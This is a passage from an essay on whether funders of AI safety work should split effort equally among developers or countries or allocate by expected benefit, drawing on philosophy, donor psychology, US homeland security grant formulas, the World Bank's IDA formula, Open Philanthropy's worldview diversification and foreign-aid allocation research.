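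Taurek considered which rules people could agree on in advance. In his example, a Coast Guard captain must choose between sailing to a large group at the north end of a volcanic island and a handful of people in the south. Someone who owns a drug may give it to a friend, but every islander has an equal claim on the captain's ship, so he owes them a justification. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to sail north, because the islanders could all have accepted a policy of saving the larger group before they knew where they would be.

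In the drug example, if you are equally likely to be any of the six people, you have a 5/6 chance of survival under a policy of saving the five and a 1/2 chance under a coin toss. People who agree on a policy under this kind of uncertainty therefore have reason to choose something close to maximisation.

People who already know their position may not want a rule that maximises benefit. If a minority live permanently in the south, a ship that always goes to the larger group is worth less to them. Taurek thinks they might insist on equal benefits, lower contributions or compensation elsewhere if they had enough bargaining power. Governments deciding whether to join a common safety fund would often be in this situation. A country whose only developer refuses to admit evaluators can predict that a maximising fund will send it very little.

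This makes equal shares attractive when the alternative is no agreement. The argument is less convincing as an account of fairness, because the parties that can hold out may not be the ones that need the most help. The southerners' other demands may also be easier to meet. For example, the reluctant country could join at a lower rate while the evaluators stayed where they did the most good. The argument hardly applies to a private funder, who doesn't need the recipients' consent to a general rule.

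### When nobody can rank the recipients

If a funder has no reason to think one recipient is more tractable than another, it seems sensible to treat them alike. A funder maximising expected benefit would often do the same, because an equal split has the greatest expected benefit when expected tractability and existing effort are equal and returns diminish. Ignorance alone therefore gives no reason to prefer equal shares to maximisation.

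Equal shares and the greatest expected benefit again lead to different allocations if the funder knows what each recipient already has. Suppose the funder can't tell whether safety work is more tractable at one developer than another, but knows that A, B and C have 40, 10 and 0 safety staff. On the logarithmic curve, 30 more researchers do the most good if none go to A, 10 go to B and 20 go to C, which brings B and C up to 20 each. Giving each developer 10 would ignore the 40 people A already has.

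Funders are also rarely this ignorant. They usually know something about which developers let researchers study unreleased models, and even weak evidence is a reason to make the shares slightly unequal. How unequal they should be depends on how well anyone can measure tractability.

### What counts as one recipient

The main objection to equal shares is that the result depends on how you count. Suppose country X has three frontier developers, country Y has one, and a fund has twelve evaluators to place.

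| What the fund counts | Evaluators in X | Evaluators in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 (3 at each of three) | 3 |
| Countries | 6 (2 at each of three) | 6 |
| Companies, after two in X merge | 8 (4 at each of two) | 4 |
| Residents, if X has 50 million and Y has 250 million | 2 | 10 |

If the fund divides its effort equally among the four companies, country X gets three quarters because it has three of them. If the fund divides its effort equally between the two countries, each gets half, and Y's only developer gets three times as much as each developer in X. The models and the people at risk are the same in both cases. If the fund counts companies, a merger in X would also send an extra evaluator to Y, even if nothing else about the merged companies changed.

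The argument from ignorance has the same problem. "We have no reason to favour any company" and "we have no reason to favour either country" both sound reasonable, but they lead to different splits. A maximiser doesn't have this problem, because the benefit of moving an evaluator from one developer to another doesn't depend on whether you list developers by company or by country.

One reply is to count whoever has the claims. If people have them, the last row is right, provided that each country's models endanger only its own residents. If the models of all four developers threaten both countries, an evaluator at any of them protects everyone, so counting people doesn't tell the fund which developer should get the evaluators. The fund would need another way to choose, such as asking where evaluators would reduce the risk most.

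Countries themselves might also have claims. Wintein and Heilmann argue that groups can have claims as well as individuals. In the joint project, Anna and Beta together have a claim to the whole 20, although neither has a claim to all of it alone. The residents of a country might similarly have a joint claim to protection. But if that claim comes from the residents' needs, 250 million people should presumably have a stronger claim than 50 million, which again leads to shares per person.

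The best reply is probably that the parties to an agreement decide what counts as a unit. If governments create the fund, each government could get one share, much as a region might get a seat on an expert panel. If companies create it, each company could get one. X would then prefer an agreement among companies and Y an agreement among governments, so the parties would have to bargain over the unit. Still, they could settle it once, whereas estimates of tractability need regular revision. This reply supports equal shares as a workable convention but doesn't show that a company or a country deserves an equal share.

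### Why people like to split help

Experiments suggest that many people dislike giving all their help to one recipient. In a 2011 chapter, Baron and Szymanska studied choices between two charities in which splitting a donation was less efficient, and found that people tended to split it anyway. Chan and Feldman later repeated four of the chapter's studies with 1,403 American participants recruited online. In one version of the question, the effect size for preferring some diversification was 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.78). FORRT's *Heuristics and Biases in Charity*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists Chan and Feldman's 2025 paper as a success because at least four of its five hypotheses held up.

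*Heuristics and biases in charity*, a forum post about the original chapter, treats diversification as a bias, alongside scope insensitivity, the tendency to ignore how large a problem is. In the post's example, three groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively, from drowning in oil.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Spreading the Wealth*, Sharps and Schroeder give a more sympathetic explanation, which is that choosing one requester feels unfair to the others, even when nobody is watching. Their 2019 paper, *The preference for distributed helping*, reports six main experiments and three follow-ups, with 3,016 participants in total. Participants generally preferred dividing help among several people who had asked for it over giving it all to one of them. Reputation may also matter, since *Distributing Help Enhances Moral Judgment* (2026) links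 how people split donations to how moral they seem to others. But reputation can't be the whole explanation if people also split their help in private.

A third line of research is harder to explain as a moral judgement. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports four studies in which people divided money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over future periods or chose from a menu. Subtle changes in presentation led people to group the options differently, and their allocations changed with the grouping. Psychologists call this partition dependence. In a fifth study, the effect was weaker in some people.

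*Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020) revisits one of these experiments, in which people divided financial aid among income groups. Here the counting problem appears in how people behave. If they spread aid evenly over the categories on a form, the poor will receive more when the form has three low-income categories and one high-income category than when it has one of each.

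The effect doesn't appear in every setting. In *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, Zax, Bass and colleagues revisited the fourth Fox study with three experiments in which 300 participants chose among varieties of candy spread across bowls. They found no clear evidence that the grouping changed people's choices, though they don't dispute that partition dependence exists.

People who divide resources equally are probably making partly a moral judgement and partly a mistake. The feeling that it is unfair to ignore someone who has asked for help is a moral one, and it resembles Broome's idea that equal claims call for equal treatment. But someone who believes that each beneficiary has an equal claim should give each the same amount however the form groups them. To the extent that allocations follow the grouping, people seem to be spreading resources over whatever categories they see.

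*Many obstacles to effective giving* suggests telling donors how to give more effectively, to test whether they give ineffectively out of preference or for lack of information. If they only lacked information, providing it should fix the problem. The paper predicts it will help somewhat, but many donors will keep choosing less effective options because they prefer them. That result would rule out simple ignorance as the explanation, though people can also have a stable preference for a bad reason.

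For safety effort, showing the same person both descriptions of the four developers would be more revealing. Someone who gives each company a quarter and then gives each country half has made incompatible choices. If she can explain which one she stands by, perhaps because a country's residents have a claim to protection, others can examine her moral judgement. She may also reject both splits, because the people in Sharps and Schroeder's experiments had asked for help for themselves, whereas safety work at a frontier developer mostly helps other people.

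## Compromise rules: guaranteed minimums, formulas and divided budgets

A funder who finds both arguments partly convincing can give every recipient a guaranteed minimum and divide the rest by expected benefit. The size of the minimum matters a lot, because a small one can reduce the total benefit only slightly. In the earlier example, a funder has 110 units of effort to divide among three recipients with tractability 10, 3 and 1. The table shows how much of the greatest possible benefit remains if each recipient must get at least 10 or 20 units and the funder allocates the rest as well as it can.

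| Guaranteed minimum | Constant returns | Square-root curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 units each | 85% | 98% | over 99% |
| 20 units each | 71% | 92% | 99% |
| Equal split (36.7 each) | 47% | 77% | 91% |

On the square-root curve, doubling the guaranteed minimum more than triples the loss, because the first units taken from the best recipient are the ones that contributed the least there. With constant returns, the loss doubles.

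These figures assume that the funder knows the curve and how tractable each area is. In practice, minimums have come from legislation and negotiation, and the rule for dividing the rest has often been a rough substitute for expected benefit.

### American homeland security grants

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States Congress gave the states money to prepare for terrorism. The USA PATRIOT Act guaranteed each state 0.75% of the main grants, so the fifty states together received 37.5% before any other rule applied. *First Responder Grant Formulas* (Reese, 2004) explains that the Act didn't specify how to divide the remainder, and that the Department of Homeland Security chose to do so by population.

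In the 2005 financial year the two main state programmes had $1.5 billion between them. Each state first got $11.25 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Funding in Homeland Security Grant Legislation* (2005). The District of Columbia and Puerto Rico got the same. That left about $3.10 for each resident of the country. Applying the formula to population estimates for 2002 gives roughly these amounts per person:

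| State | Population | From the guarantee | From the population share | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 0.5 million | $22.50 | $3.10 | $25.60 |
| New York | 19.2 million | $0.60 | $3.10 | $3.70 |
| California | 35.1 million | $0.30 | $3.10 | $3.40 |

If the department had divided the whole $1.5 billion by population, it would have given out about $5.10 per resident. Wyoming would have received $2.6 million instead of $12.8 million. California would have received about $60 million more than it did, and New York about $28 million more.

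The table makes the system look more lopsided than it was because it leaves out a separate $860 million for large cities, which the department did divide by threat and risk. With that money included, the guarantees took about a quarter of the total rather than 39%.

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, argued in 2004 that the grants should not "remain a program for general revenue sharing". It wanted them to follow risk and vulnerability, and it put Washington and New York City at the top of any list. Its objection applied to both the guarantee and the population share, because neither took account of where an attack was likely or what it would destroy. The 60% of the money outside the guarantee therefore followed expected benefit only to the extent that population tracks risk.

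Supporters of the guarantee argue that every state should be prepared to some degree. The Commission accepted part of this, writing that "every state and city needs to have some minimum infrastructure for emergency response". An expected-value maximiser could accept it too if the first few million dollars in Wyoming would pay for an emergency plan and working radios, while another few million in California would only slightly improve what California already has. But that argument supports giving each state enough to buy the plan and the radios, whereas a guarantee of 0.75% rises and falls with the budget. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the guarantee would drop from $11.25 million to $7.13 million in 2006, though nothing suggests that the cost of basic preparedness had fallen by a third.

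Politics probably explains more of the figure. Every state has two senators, while House seats follow population, and the Senate's bills guaranteed small states more. In 2004 the Senate passed a bill that let each state take the larger of 0.75% of the state grants or a share based on population. The House bill guaranteed 0.25%, or 0.45% for states on an international border. The Commission preferred the House version, and the White House worried that even those amounts would limit what it could send to high-risk areas. *Homeland Security Grant Formulas* (Reese 2005) describes the next round, in which a Senate bill offered 0.55% and the House repeated its earlier figures. If the Senate would not have agreed to a national grant programme without the guarantee, then the guarantee made that programme possible as well as paying for some readiness in Wyoming.

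The bills also differed in how the guarantee worked. The Senate's 2005 bill would have given every state a *base* amount before dividing the remainder. The House bill set a *minimum*, so the department would have divided all the money by risk and then topped up only the states that fell short. If Wyoming's risk had earned it 0.20% of the funds, the House bill would have raised its share to the 0.25% minimum.

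The difference is large in the example of the thirty researchers. Suppose none of the three developers has safety staff yet, their k values are again 6, 3 and 1, and the funder promises each developer at least four researchers.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Minimum of 4 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 4 |
| Base of 4, then the other eighteen in the ratio 6:3:1 | 14.8 | 9.4 | 5.8 |

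The last two rows guarantee C the same number of researchers, but A loses more than three researchers under the base and less than one under the minimum. A loses more under the base only because the second step ignores the people C received in the first. A funder who counted C's first four people when placing the other eighteen would send C nobody else and arrive at the allocation in the middle row.

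The department made this change for the 2007 financial year. Reese and Maguire (2008), in *Distribution of Homeland Security Grants in FY2007 and P.L. 110-53*, report that it first allocated all the money by risk and expected effectiveness, then topped up any state below 0.75%. A law passed in August 2007 cut the minimum to 0.375% for 2008 and to 0.35% by 2012.

The lower percentage reduced each state's guarantee only slightly, because it applied to city grants as well as state grants. Together these came to $1.77 billion, so each state was guaranteed about $6.6 million. The old rule, applied to the $950 million for states alone, would have guaranteed $7.1 million. Large states gained more from the switch to a minimum than from the lower percentage, because a state whose risk qualified it for more than the minimum no longer got the guaranteed sum on top.

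In exchange, the formula became less open. Anybody could check the old one with a calculator. The new one gave each jurisdiction a risk score, with up to 20 points for threat and up to 80 for vulnerability and consequences, but the department didn't publish the exact calculation. Reese and Maguire add that the department also hadn't explained how it moved money to states below the minimum. A rival who distrusts the funder has more reason to accept a guaranteed 0.75% than a score that the rival can't check.

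None of this shows whether either system prevented more harm than the other. The grants paid for preparation against rare attacks, and the budgets don't show what California would have done with another $60 million. The closest parallel in AI safety is a guaranteed minimum for regions rather than developers, because a state's emergency services mostly protect its own residents.

### The World Bank's formula for poor countries

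The International Development Association is the part of the World Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. It has 78 eligible countries and far more demand than money. The International Development Association's *Additions to IDA Resources* (2025) sets out the rules for its current three-year round. Each country gets a base of about $20 million a year, and a formula divides most of the rest:

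allocation above the base ∝ rating³ × population × (income per person)^(−0.125)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The rating combines three scores:

rating = 0.24 × policy + 0.68 × government + 0.08 × portfolio

The policy score averages the Association's marks for economic management, structural policies such as trade, and social inclusion. The government score covers public administration, budgeting, property rights and corruption. The portfolio score reflects how well the Association's existing projects in the country are going. The marks run from 1 to 6.

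Suppose two invented countries, M and N, share $340 million for a year. After $20 million each, $300 million is left for the formula.

| | Country M | Country N |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Income per person | $1,600 | $800 |
| Policy, government, portfolio | 3.5, 4.0, 4.0 | 3.5, 2.5, 4.0 |
| Rating | 3.88 | 2.86 |
| Rating cubed | 58.4 | 23.4 |
| Income factor | 0.398 | 0.434 |
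| Share of the $300 million | 70% | 30% |
| Total, with the base | $229 million | $111 million |

N is half as rich as M, which raises its allocation by only 9% relative to M's, while its weaker government cuts the allocation by 60%. The formula also treats population as a measure of need, and allocations rise in proportion to it. But between two countries of the same size, performance matters far more than poverty.

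The base hardly affects this result, but it would matter a great deal if N were tiny. If N had 200,000 people instead of 10 million, the formula would give it $2.6 million and the base would raise that to $22.6 million, or $113 per person, compared with $32 per person for M.

The Association sets a base because running a programme in any country has fixed costs. A team, an office and a first set of projects cost much the same in a small island state as in a larger country, so $2.6 million might pay for little besides the administration. This is the threshold problem from the example in which fifteen people made a working safety team and ten achieved nothing. A maximiser choosing between a full programme and no programme for N might well choose none, but the base rules that out.

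The base is also fairly cheap. Even if all 78 countries drew it for three years, it would take about $4.7 billion, or 8%, of the $58.1 billion that the Association expects to allocate by performance. The American states' guarantee, by comparison, took 37.5%.

The base has grown, though, from 1.1 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) a year to 15 million, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026). The biggest rise, from 4 million, came in the round that began in 2017. That round also weakened the reward for performance by lowering the exponent on the rating from 4 to 3; it had been 5 until 2014. M's rating would have counted 4.6 times as much as N's at an exponent of 5, and it counts 2.5 times as much at 3.

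A maximiser could in principle derive that exponent. If the rating measures tractability, t, and the marginal benefit of x dollars per person is t × x^(−η), then making marginal benefit equal everywhere gives

x ∝ t^(1/η)

An exponent of 3 is therefore right if η is one third, which means that returns diminish rather slowly. The exponent should be 2 on the square-root curve, where η is one half, and 1 on the logarithmic curve. The International Development Association says it lowered the exponent to favour poorer countries, particularly fragile ones, and not because it had a new estimate of returns. The exponent is a negotiated balance between two aims, although the formula makes it look calculated.

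The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group says the overriding objective is to get the greatest marginal impact from scarce money. The group will evaluate whether the money reaches countries with better ratings and greater needs, but it can't fully test whether that produces more development. Economists disagree about whether aid does more good in well-governed countries, so the cube could penalize N too much or too little.

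The formula has also gained exceptions. Fragile countries can get extra money from a separate envelope of $8.8 billion. For certain countries in intense conflict, the Association uses a rating of 2.5 when the true rating is lower, which amounts to a guaranteed minimum inside the formula. Some large borrowers are capped at 7% of the money for countries. The share of the Association's resources governed by the performance formula, base included, fell from 91.5% in the round that began in 2008 to 58.1% in the current one. Some of the difference went to funds for regional projects and crises, so not all of the drop is a retreat from the formula. Still, a safety fund that adopted a simple compromise should expect requests to complicate it.

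Such a fund would also have to produce the ratings. The Association rates each country on 16 criteria every year, with written guidance and a review to keep the ratings consistent between regions. No organisation rates frontier developers this way and uses the results to divide money. The fund could copy the base more easily if it first worked out what a useful programme costs and set the amount accordingly.

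### Dividing a budget among moral outlooks

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, didn't know which moral outlook to judge recipients by, and better data on them couldn't settle the question. Holden Karnofsky, then the organisation's head, explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why it would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible instead of backing only its best guess. He used "worldview" for a set of debatable beliefs, about facts and methods as well as values, that favours one kind of giving.

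His clearest example compares helping people with helping chickens. By the estimates he used, $100 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saved about a year of human life. A dollar spent on persuading companies to stop caging hens spared more than 200 hens, and if each gained two years of life that was 25% better, the dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. If a hen-year counts as much as a human year, the hen campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it counts a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much. If hens don't matter morally, the campaigns do no good. The two uses of money come out about equal only within a narrow range of values, so a funder who picks any one value will usually give all the money to one of them.

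Karnofsky begins with the case for putting the whole budget where the expected benefit is greatest. If a grant would be 10,000 times as good as the alternative under one outlook, even a 1% chance that the outlook is right makes the grant better in expectation. Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them, but a philanthropist isn't ruined when one grant achieves nothing, so the usual reason to diversify doesn't apply.

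His first reply relies only on expected value. He guessed that, past a certain point, giving ten times as much to a cause would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose one of ten outlooks is five times as good as each of the others, so that a standard grant achieves 5 units under the best outlook and 1 under each of the rest. Putting all ten grants into the best outlook would only double its result, to 10 units, while giving one grant to each outlook would achieve 5 + 9 = 14.

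But this argument doesn't support equal shares either. If the same diminishing returns hold along the whole curve, the best split gives the top outlook ten times as much as each of the others, or 53% of the budget, and achieves 15.7. The argument also weakens quickly as the differences between outlooks grow. Dividing the budget evenly among the ten beats giving it all to the best one only while the best is less than nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky says that a difference of orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns, and with hens the difference could be a factor of 10,000.

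Karnofsky therefore used another argument for the hard cases, based on bargaining. In it, people with different fundamental values must agree on how to use money before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up rich will fund the others' best causes until returns there diminish sharply. On his numbers, the rich person gives up at most half of what they could have achieved by their own values, and everyone else gains enormously.

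Open Philanthropy went further in a 2018 update, arguing that the expected-value calculation may not even be well defined. Suppose you think it equally likely that a chicken matters 1% as much as a person and that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. Measured in chickens, a person is worth 100 on the first view and some enormous number, say a million, on the second. The average is about 500,000, so helping the 1,000 people is now more than a thousand times better. Changing the unit reversed the answer, even though your beliefs barely changed.

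The simplest way around this is to give each outlook half the money. Open Philanthropy called an even split blunt and unprincipled and treated it only as a starting point. An even split also depends on how the outlooks are counted. The update named four combinations of views but merged two of them because both favour work on the long-term future. Under equal shares, that merger would reduce the work's share of the budget from half to a third.

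To improve on the even split, it proposed giving more money to outlooks that seem more plausible or have more at stake. It also proposed **fairness agreements**, in which the funder imagines each outlook as a person, asks what deal these people would have made when they knew less, and then honours that deal. For example, suppose one group cares most about the long-term future and another cares most about the present. They might have agreed that the first group gets extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turns out to be above one level, and the second group gets extra money if the risk turns out to be below another. Both could expect to gain, because each would have more money in the situation where it could use the money best.

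The idea is attractive because it lets a funder give more to good opportunities without requiring a common unit. Its weakness is that the deal is hypothetical, so the funder has to guess what each side would have expected before looking at the evidence. Someone who wants more money for one side can lower that guess until the evidence looks surprisingly strong. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had not settled how to find such deals.

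One of Open Philanthropy's own examples shows how much good a split can give up. Suppose a funder can improve a million years of hens' lives for every $1,000, and counts a hen-year as 0.5% of a human year. Spending $1 million on hens then does as much good as improving 5 million human years. The funder also finds a rare chance to improve 2 million human years for the same price, which is a thousand times better than the usual options for helping people. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for taking that chance, but measured on a single scale of human years, doing so gives up the equivalent of 3 million.

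Defenders of the split can answer that the 3 million exists only if 0.5% is the right exchange rate, which is what the outlooks disagree about. I don't see how to call the sum a loss without taking a side in that disagreement. But someone who accepts a common unit should find the objection decisive unless diminishing returns or the practical benefits of splitting outweigh it. Those benefits are real but modest. A funder active in several fields keeps staff who can expand whichever one later looks best, learns faster from fields with quick results, and is useful to donors who don't share its best guess.

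The 2018 plan mixed several rules. Work on the long-term future would probably get more than half the money. Policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year. At least about 10% would go to "straightforward charity", such as the health programmes GiveWell recommends, and the funder would top up this share only if the other rules left it short. Karnofsky thought that, for this share, less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than half clearly too much. He didn't think small donors should copy the approach, even those giving $100,000 a year.

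Most disagreements over safety effort are less deep than the disagreement about hens. Two funders who rank Developers A and C differently usually disagree about what researchers could achieve there. Both could measure that in harm avoided, so the argument from missing units gives them little reason to split the budget. The argument might apply to a fund whose member governments care about different harms, with one putting loss of control over AI systems first and another putting misuse first, for reasons that no evidence would change.

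### Weighted lotteries

When effort can't be split, a funder can still compromise with a weighted lottery like Broome's. Suppose an evaluator has one free month, which would produce 6 units of expected benefit at Developer A, 3 at B or 1 at C. Sending the evaluator to A produces the most, and a draw with equal chances produces 3.3 on average. A draw that gives A a 60% chance, B 30% and C 10% produces 4.6. It gives C a chance of scrutiny, and if the funder repeats the draw every month, no developer can be sure the evaluator will stay away. But it produces 23% less expected benefit than always choosing A, and about one month in ten the funder will knowingly send the evaluator to C, where the work does the least good. This draw sets the chances in proportion to expected benefit, whereas Broome's lottery sets them by the strength of people's claims. If the people at risk from all three models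 had equally strong claims, his lottery would give each developer the same chance and the average would fall back to 3.3.

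## Should recipients who are harder to help get less? The foreign aid debate

In the World Bank example, people in Country N were half as rich as people in Country M, yet N got less than half as much money because it had a weaker government. Aid economists have tried to measure how much less a dollar achieves under a weak government. They also disagree about whether people should lose aid because of how their country is run.

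### The cheapest way to reduce poverty

The best-known case for sending aid where it works best comes from two economists at the World Bank, Collier and Dollar (1999), in *Aid Allocation and Poverty Reduction*. They started by estimating how aid affects growth, using 349 four-year episodes between 1974 and 1997. To measure policy they took the Bank's own ratings, which cover twenty subjects, from trade to safety nets, on a scale of 1 to 6. Their estimates imply that

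extra growth = 0.185 × policy − 0.072 × aid

Aid here is measured as a percentage of national income, and extra growth is the number of percentage points the growth rate would rise if aid increased by 1% of national income. In an average country, with a policy rating of 3.3 and aid worth 2% of income, that increase would add 0.47 points. Aid does more under better policies, but its returns diminish. At a rating of 3.3, more aid stops raising growth once aid reaches about 8.5% of income.

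The next step goes from growth to poverty. Based on surveys from many countries, Collier and Dollar assumed that a 1% rise in average income cuts the number of poor people by 2%. The cost of lifting one more person out of poverty is then

cost = income per person ÷ (2 × share of people in poverty × extra growth)

The cost is low where many people are poor, because growth reaches more of them, and where incomes are low, because 1% of national income is a smaller sum.

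The efficient allocation makes this cost the same in every country that gets aid, as the equal-marginal-benefit rule requires. The table applies their estimates to four invented countries. The last column shows how much aid each country should get if donors stop giving when helping one more person costs $3,026.

| Invented country | Policy rating | Income per person | Share in poverty | Cost per person when aid is 2% of income | Efficient aid, % of income |
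|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, weak policy | 2.6 | $1,500 | 70% | $3,180 | 1.8 |
| Poor, average policy | 3.3 | $1,500 | 70% | $2,300 | 3.6 |
| Poor, good policy | 4.0 | $1,500 | 70% | $1,800 | 5.4 |
| Richer, good policy | 4.0 | $6,000 | 20% | $25,200 | 0 |

In Collier and Dollar's results, a country that is harder to help gets less aid, but it still gets some if enough of its people are poor. A country with good policies and little poverty, such as Chile, gets none.

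When Collier and Dollar applied the rule to real countries, most of the money went to India, which had reasonable policies, many poor people and an economy so large that diminishing returns set in late. They thought no donor would accept this, so they also calculated the best allocation with India's aid held at its actual level. The $3,026 figure comes from that version.

| How donors divide the aid | People lifted out of poverty each year |
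|---|---|
| As they actually did in 1996 | 16 million |
| Equal aid per head in every country | 18 million |
| Best division if donors also know how poor each country is | 27 million |
| Best division if donors know about policy too | 30 million |
| The same, with India's aid held fixed | 25 million |

These totals come from the April 1999 draft. Another working-paper version has about 30 million for actual aid and 80 million for the efficient allocation, so the ratio between the two also differs between versions. Later economists usually cite the journal article, Collier and Dollar's *Aid allocation and poverty reduction* (2002).

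The middle rows of the table matter most for the choice between equal shares and the greatest expected benefit. Equal aid per head would have done better than donors' actual allocations, but it would have achieved only 60% of the maximum. Allocating aid by poverty and ignoring policy would have achieved 90%. On these estimates, most of the gain comes from finding the people who need help, and much less comes from avoiding the countries that use it badly, though the last 10% is still 3 million people a year. The split depends partly on the order of the steps, since information about policy might have looked more valuable if it had been added before information about poverty.

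Actual aid rose with the quality of a country's policies up to a rating of about 3.3 and then fell, so donors were reducing aid just as it became more effective. Collier and Dollar suggest that donors concentrated on governments with much left to reform because they were trying to buy reform. But earlier work by Dollar and Craig Burnside had found that more aid didn't usually lead to better policy.

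### Circumstances and effort

A country may have bad policies because its government is careless, or because it inherited weak institutions and a divided population. Llavador and Roemer (1999), in *An Equal-Opportunity Approach to the Allocation of International Aid*, argued that this difference should affect how much aid the country gets. They separated a country's circumstances, which it can't change in the short run, from its effort, which it can. In their view, aid should make up for bad circumstances, but countries should live with the results of their own effort.

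They also objected to the word "efficient". Calling an allocation efficient because it maximises total growth sounds like a technical finding, but it rests on the utilitarian view that only the total matters.

Their rule works roughly like this:

1. Sort countries into types with similar circumstances.
2. Within each type, rank the countries by effort.
3. Compare countries that have the same rank in different types, and note the lowest growth rate among them.
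4. Choose the aid policy that makes the average of these lowest growth rates as high as possible.

In symbols, the donor chooses the aid policy x to maximise

∫₀¹ minₜ vₜ(π, x) dπ

where t is the type, π is the rank by effort from 0 to 1, and v is the growth rate that results.

For example, suppose there are two types of country, those with good circumstances and those with bad, and two levels of effort. Under the first aid policy, countries with good circumstances grow by 6% if they try hard and 3% if they don't, while those with bad circumstances grow by 2% and 1%. Under the second, the good type grows by 4% and 2% and the bad type by 3% and 1.5%. A utilitarian would pick the first policy because its average growth is higher, at 3% against about 2.6%. Llavador and Roemer would take the lowest growth rate at each level of effort and average those rates. This gives 1.5% under the first policy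 and 2.25% under the second, so they would pick the second. Under both policies, countries that try harder grow faster than others of the same type.

To apply this to real countries, they measured effort with an index of budget balance, inflation and openness to trade. They counted almost everything else that affected growth as circumstances, including initial income, ethnic divisions, political assassinations and the quality of institutions. They left out India and its aid for much the same reason Collier and Dollar did. India's policies were fairly good and it had more than half as many people as the other 55 countries combined, so it would have absorbed nearly all the money.

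They then calculated the best allocation under their own rule and under the utilitarian one. Here are some of the results, with aid as a percentage of national income:

| Country | Actual aid | Equal opportunity | Greatest total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Mali | 7.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Ethiopia | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Tanzania | 5.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Zambia | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

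The utilitarian rule gave nothing to 18 of the 55 countries, and the equal-opportunity rule gave nothing to three. But both gave many African countries much less than donors were already giving them.

Strangely, a rule meant to compensate for bad circumstances would move money from Zambia, which was in the group with the worst circumstances, to South Korea, which was in the group with the best. One reason is that Llavador and Roemer considered only policies in which aid rises in a straight line with effort. They did this to keep the calculation manageable, but it meant that a country with a low effort score could never get more, as a share of its income, than one with a high score. Another is that they equalised opportunities for growth rather than for income in the near future, which they point out would send far more to Africa.

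The version published in 2001 had the same problem. According to Cogneau and Naudet's *Qui mérite l'aide ?* ("Who deserves aid?", 2004), it gave sub-Saharan Africa 3% of the money, compared with 41% in reality, and East and South-East Asia 63%, compared with 11%. Countries with the best circumstances got 72% of all aid and those with the worst got 4%. Cogneau and Naudet conclude that the procedure contradicts the principle behind it. They seem right, so the figures are a poor argument against compensating for circumstances. The figures mostly show what happens when a donor measures effort by results that are easier to achieve in good circumstances.

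### Equal risks of poverty

Cogneau and Naudet wanted to fix the procedure while keeping the principle. They begin by noting that a 2001 version of Collier and Dollar's rule gave Solomon Islands and the Central African Republic the same aid, 4.8% of national income. By Collier and Dollar's own growth equation, though, Solomon Islands would grow almost five percentage points a year faster even if the two countries had equally good policies. A poor person in the Central African Republic would therefore have a much smaller chance of escaping poverty, for reasons nobody there could control.

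Cogneau and Naudet propose instead that aid should minimize the highest national risk of poverty in 2015. The country with the worst outlook gets money until its expected poverty rate matches that of the next worst. Then both get money until they match the third, and so on until the budget runs out. A country stops receiving more once extra aid would no longer raise its growth.

They also treat effort differently. Policy ratings were lower in poorer countries and in certain regions, so they count the part of a rating that poverty and region predict as a circumstance. They call the rest pure effort and refuse to forecast it. A government's good record therefore earns its country no extra aid, though its people still benefit from any growth that good policy brings.

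This greater equality would only slightly weaken aid's effect on total poverty. Poverty in the 108 countries was projected to fall from 61% to 27% by 2015 without any aid, mostly because of growth in India and China. Either allocation would lower it by more than six further percentage points, and Collier and Dollar's would lower it by only 0.7 points more than the equal-risk one. Equalising risk would therefore give up roughly a tenth of the poverty reduction that aid could achieve. In return, the highest national poverty rate would be 70% instead of 77%. Among the 79 countries that could still absorb more aid, the highest rate would be 30% instead of more than 50%.

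The budget in these projections was $71 billion, almost twice what donors gave in 1996. That probably makes the gap between the rules look smaller, because returns in the favoured countries diminish further when there is more money to spend. The regional pattern is also sensitive to assumptions about how growth affects poverty. South Asia got no aid when Cogneau and Naudet assumed that growth reduces poverty at the same rate everywhere, but about a third of the total when they allowed the rate to vary.

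McGillivray and Clarke propose a simpler standard, under which each country's share of aid should match its share of the world's poor. This applies the equal-share norm to each poor person, and it needs no forecasts of growth or judgements about effort. Donors did not meet this standard in 1996, when, by Collier and Dollar's count, countries with severe poverty and adequate policies had 75% of the world's poor but got 53% of the aid. But the standard ignores what the money achieves, so a government that steals half of its aid would get as much per poor person as one that steals nothing.

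Some later researchers have kept looking for a rule that combines need with disadvantage. In *Equal opportunity and poverty reduction*, Guillaumont, Nguyen‐Van and colleagues (2022) count economic vulnerability and a lack of human capital as structural handicaps, and their allocation favours poor and vulnerable countries.

### If aid doesn't work better under good policy

Collier and Dollar's argument for giving less to badly run countries depends on the coefficient of 0.185 in their growth equation. The idea that aid works better under good policy came from Burnside and Dollar, who had measured policy more narrowly. Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2004) repeated that earlier analysis with more data and no longer found reliable evidence for the idea.

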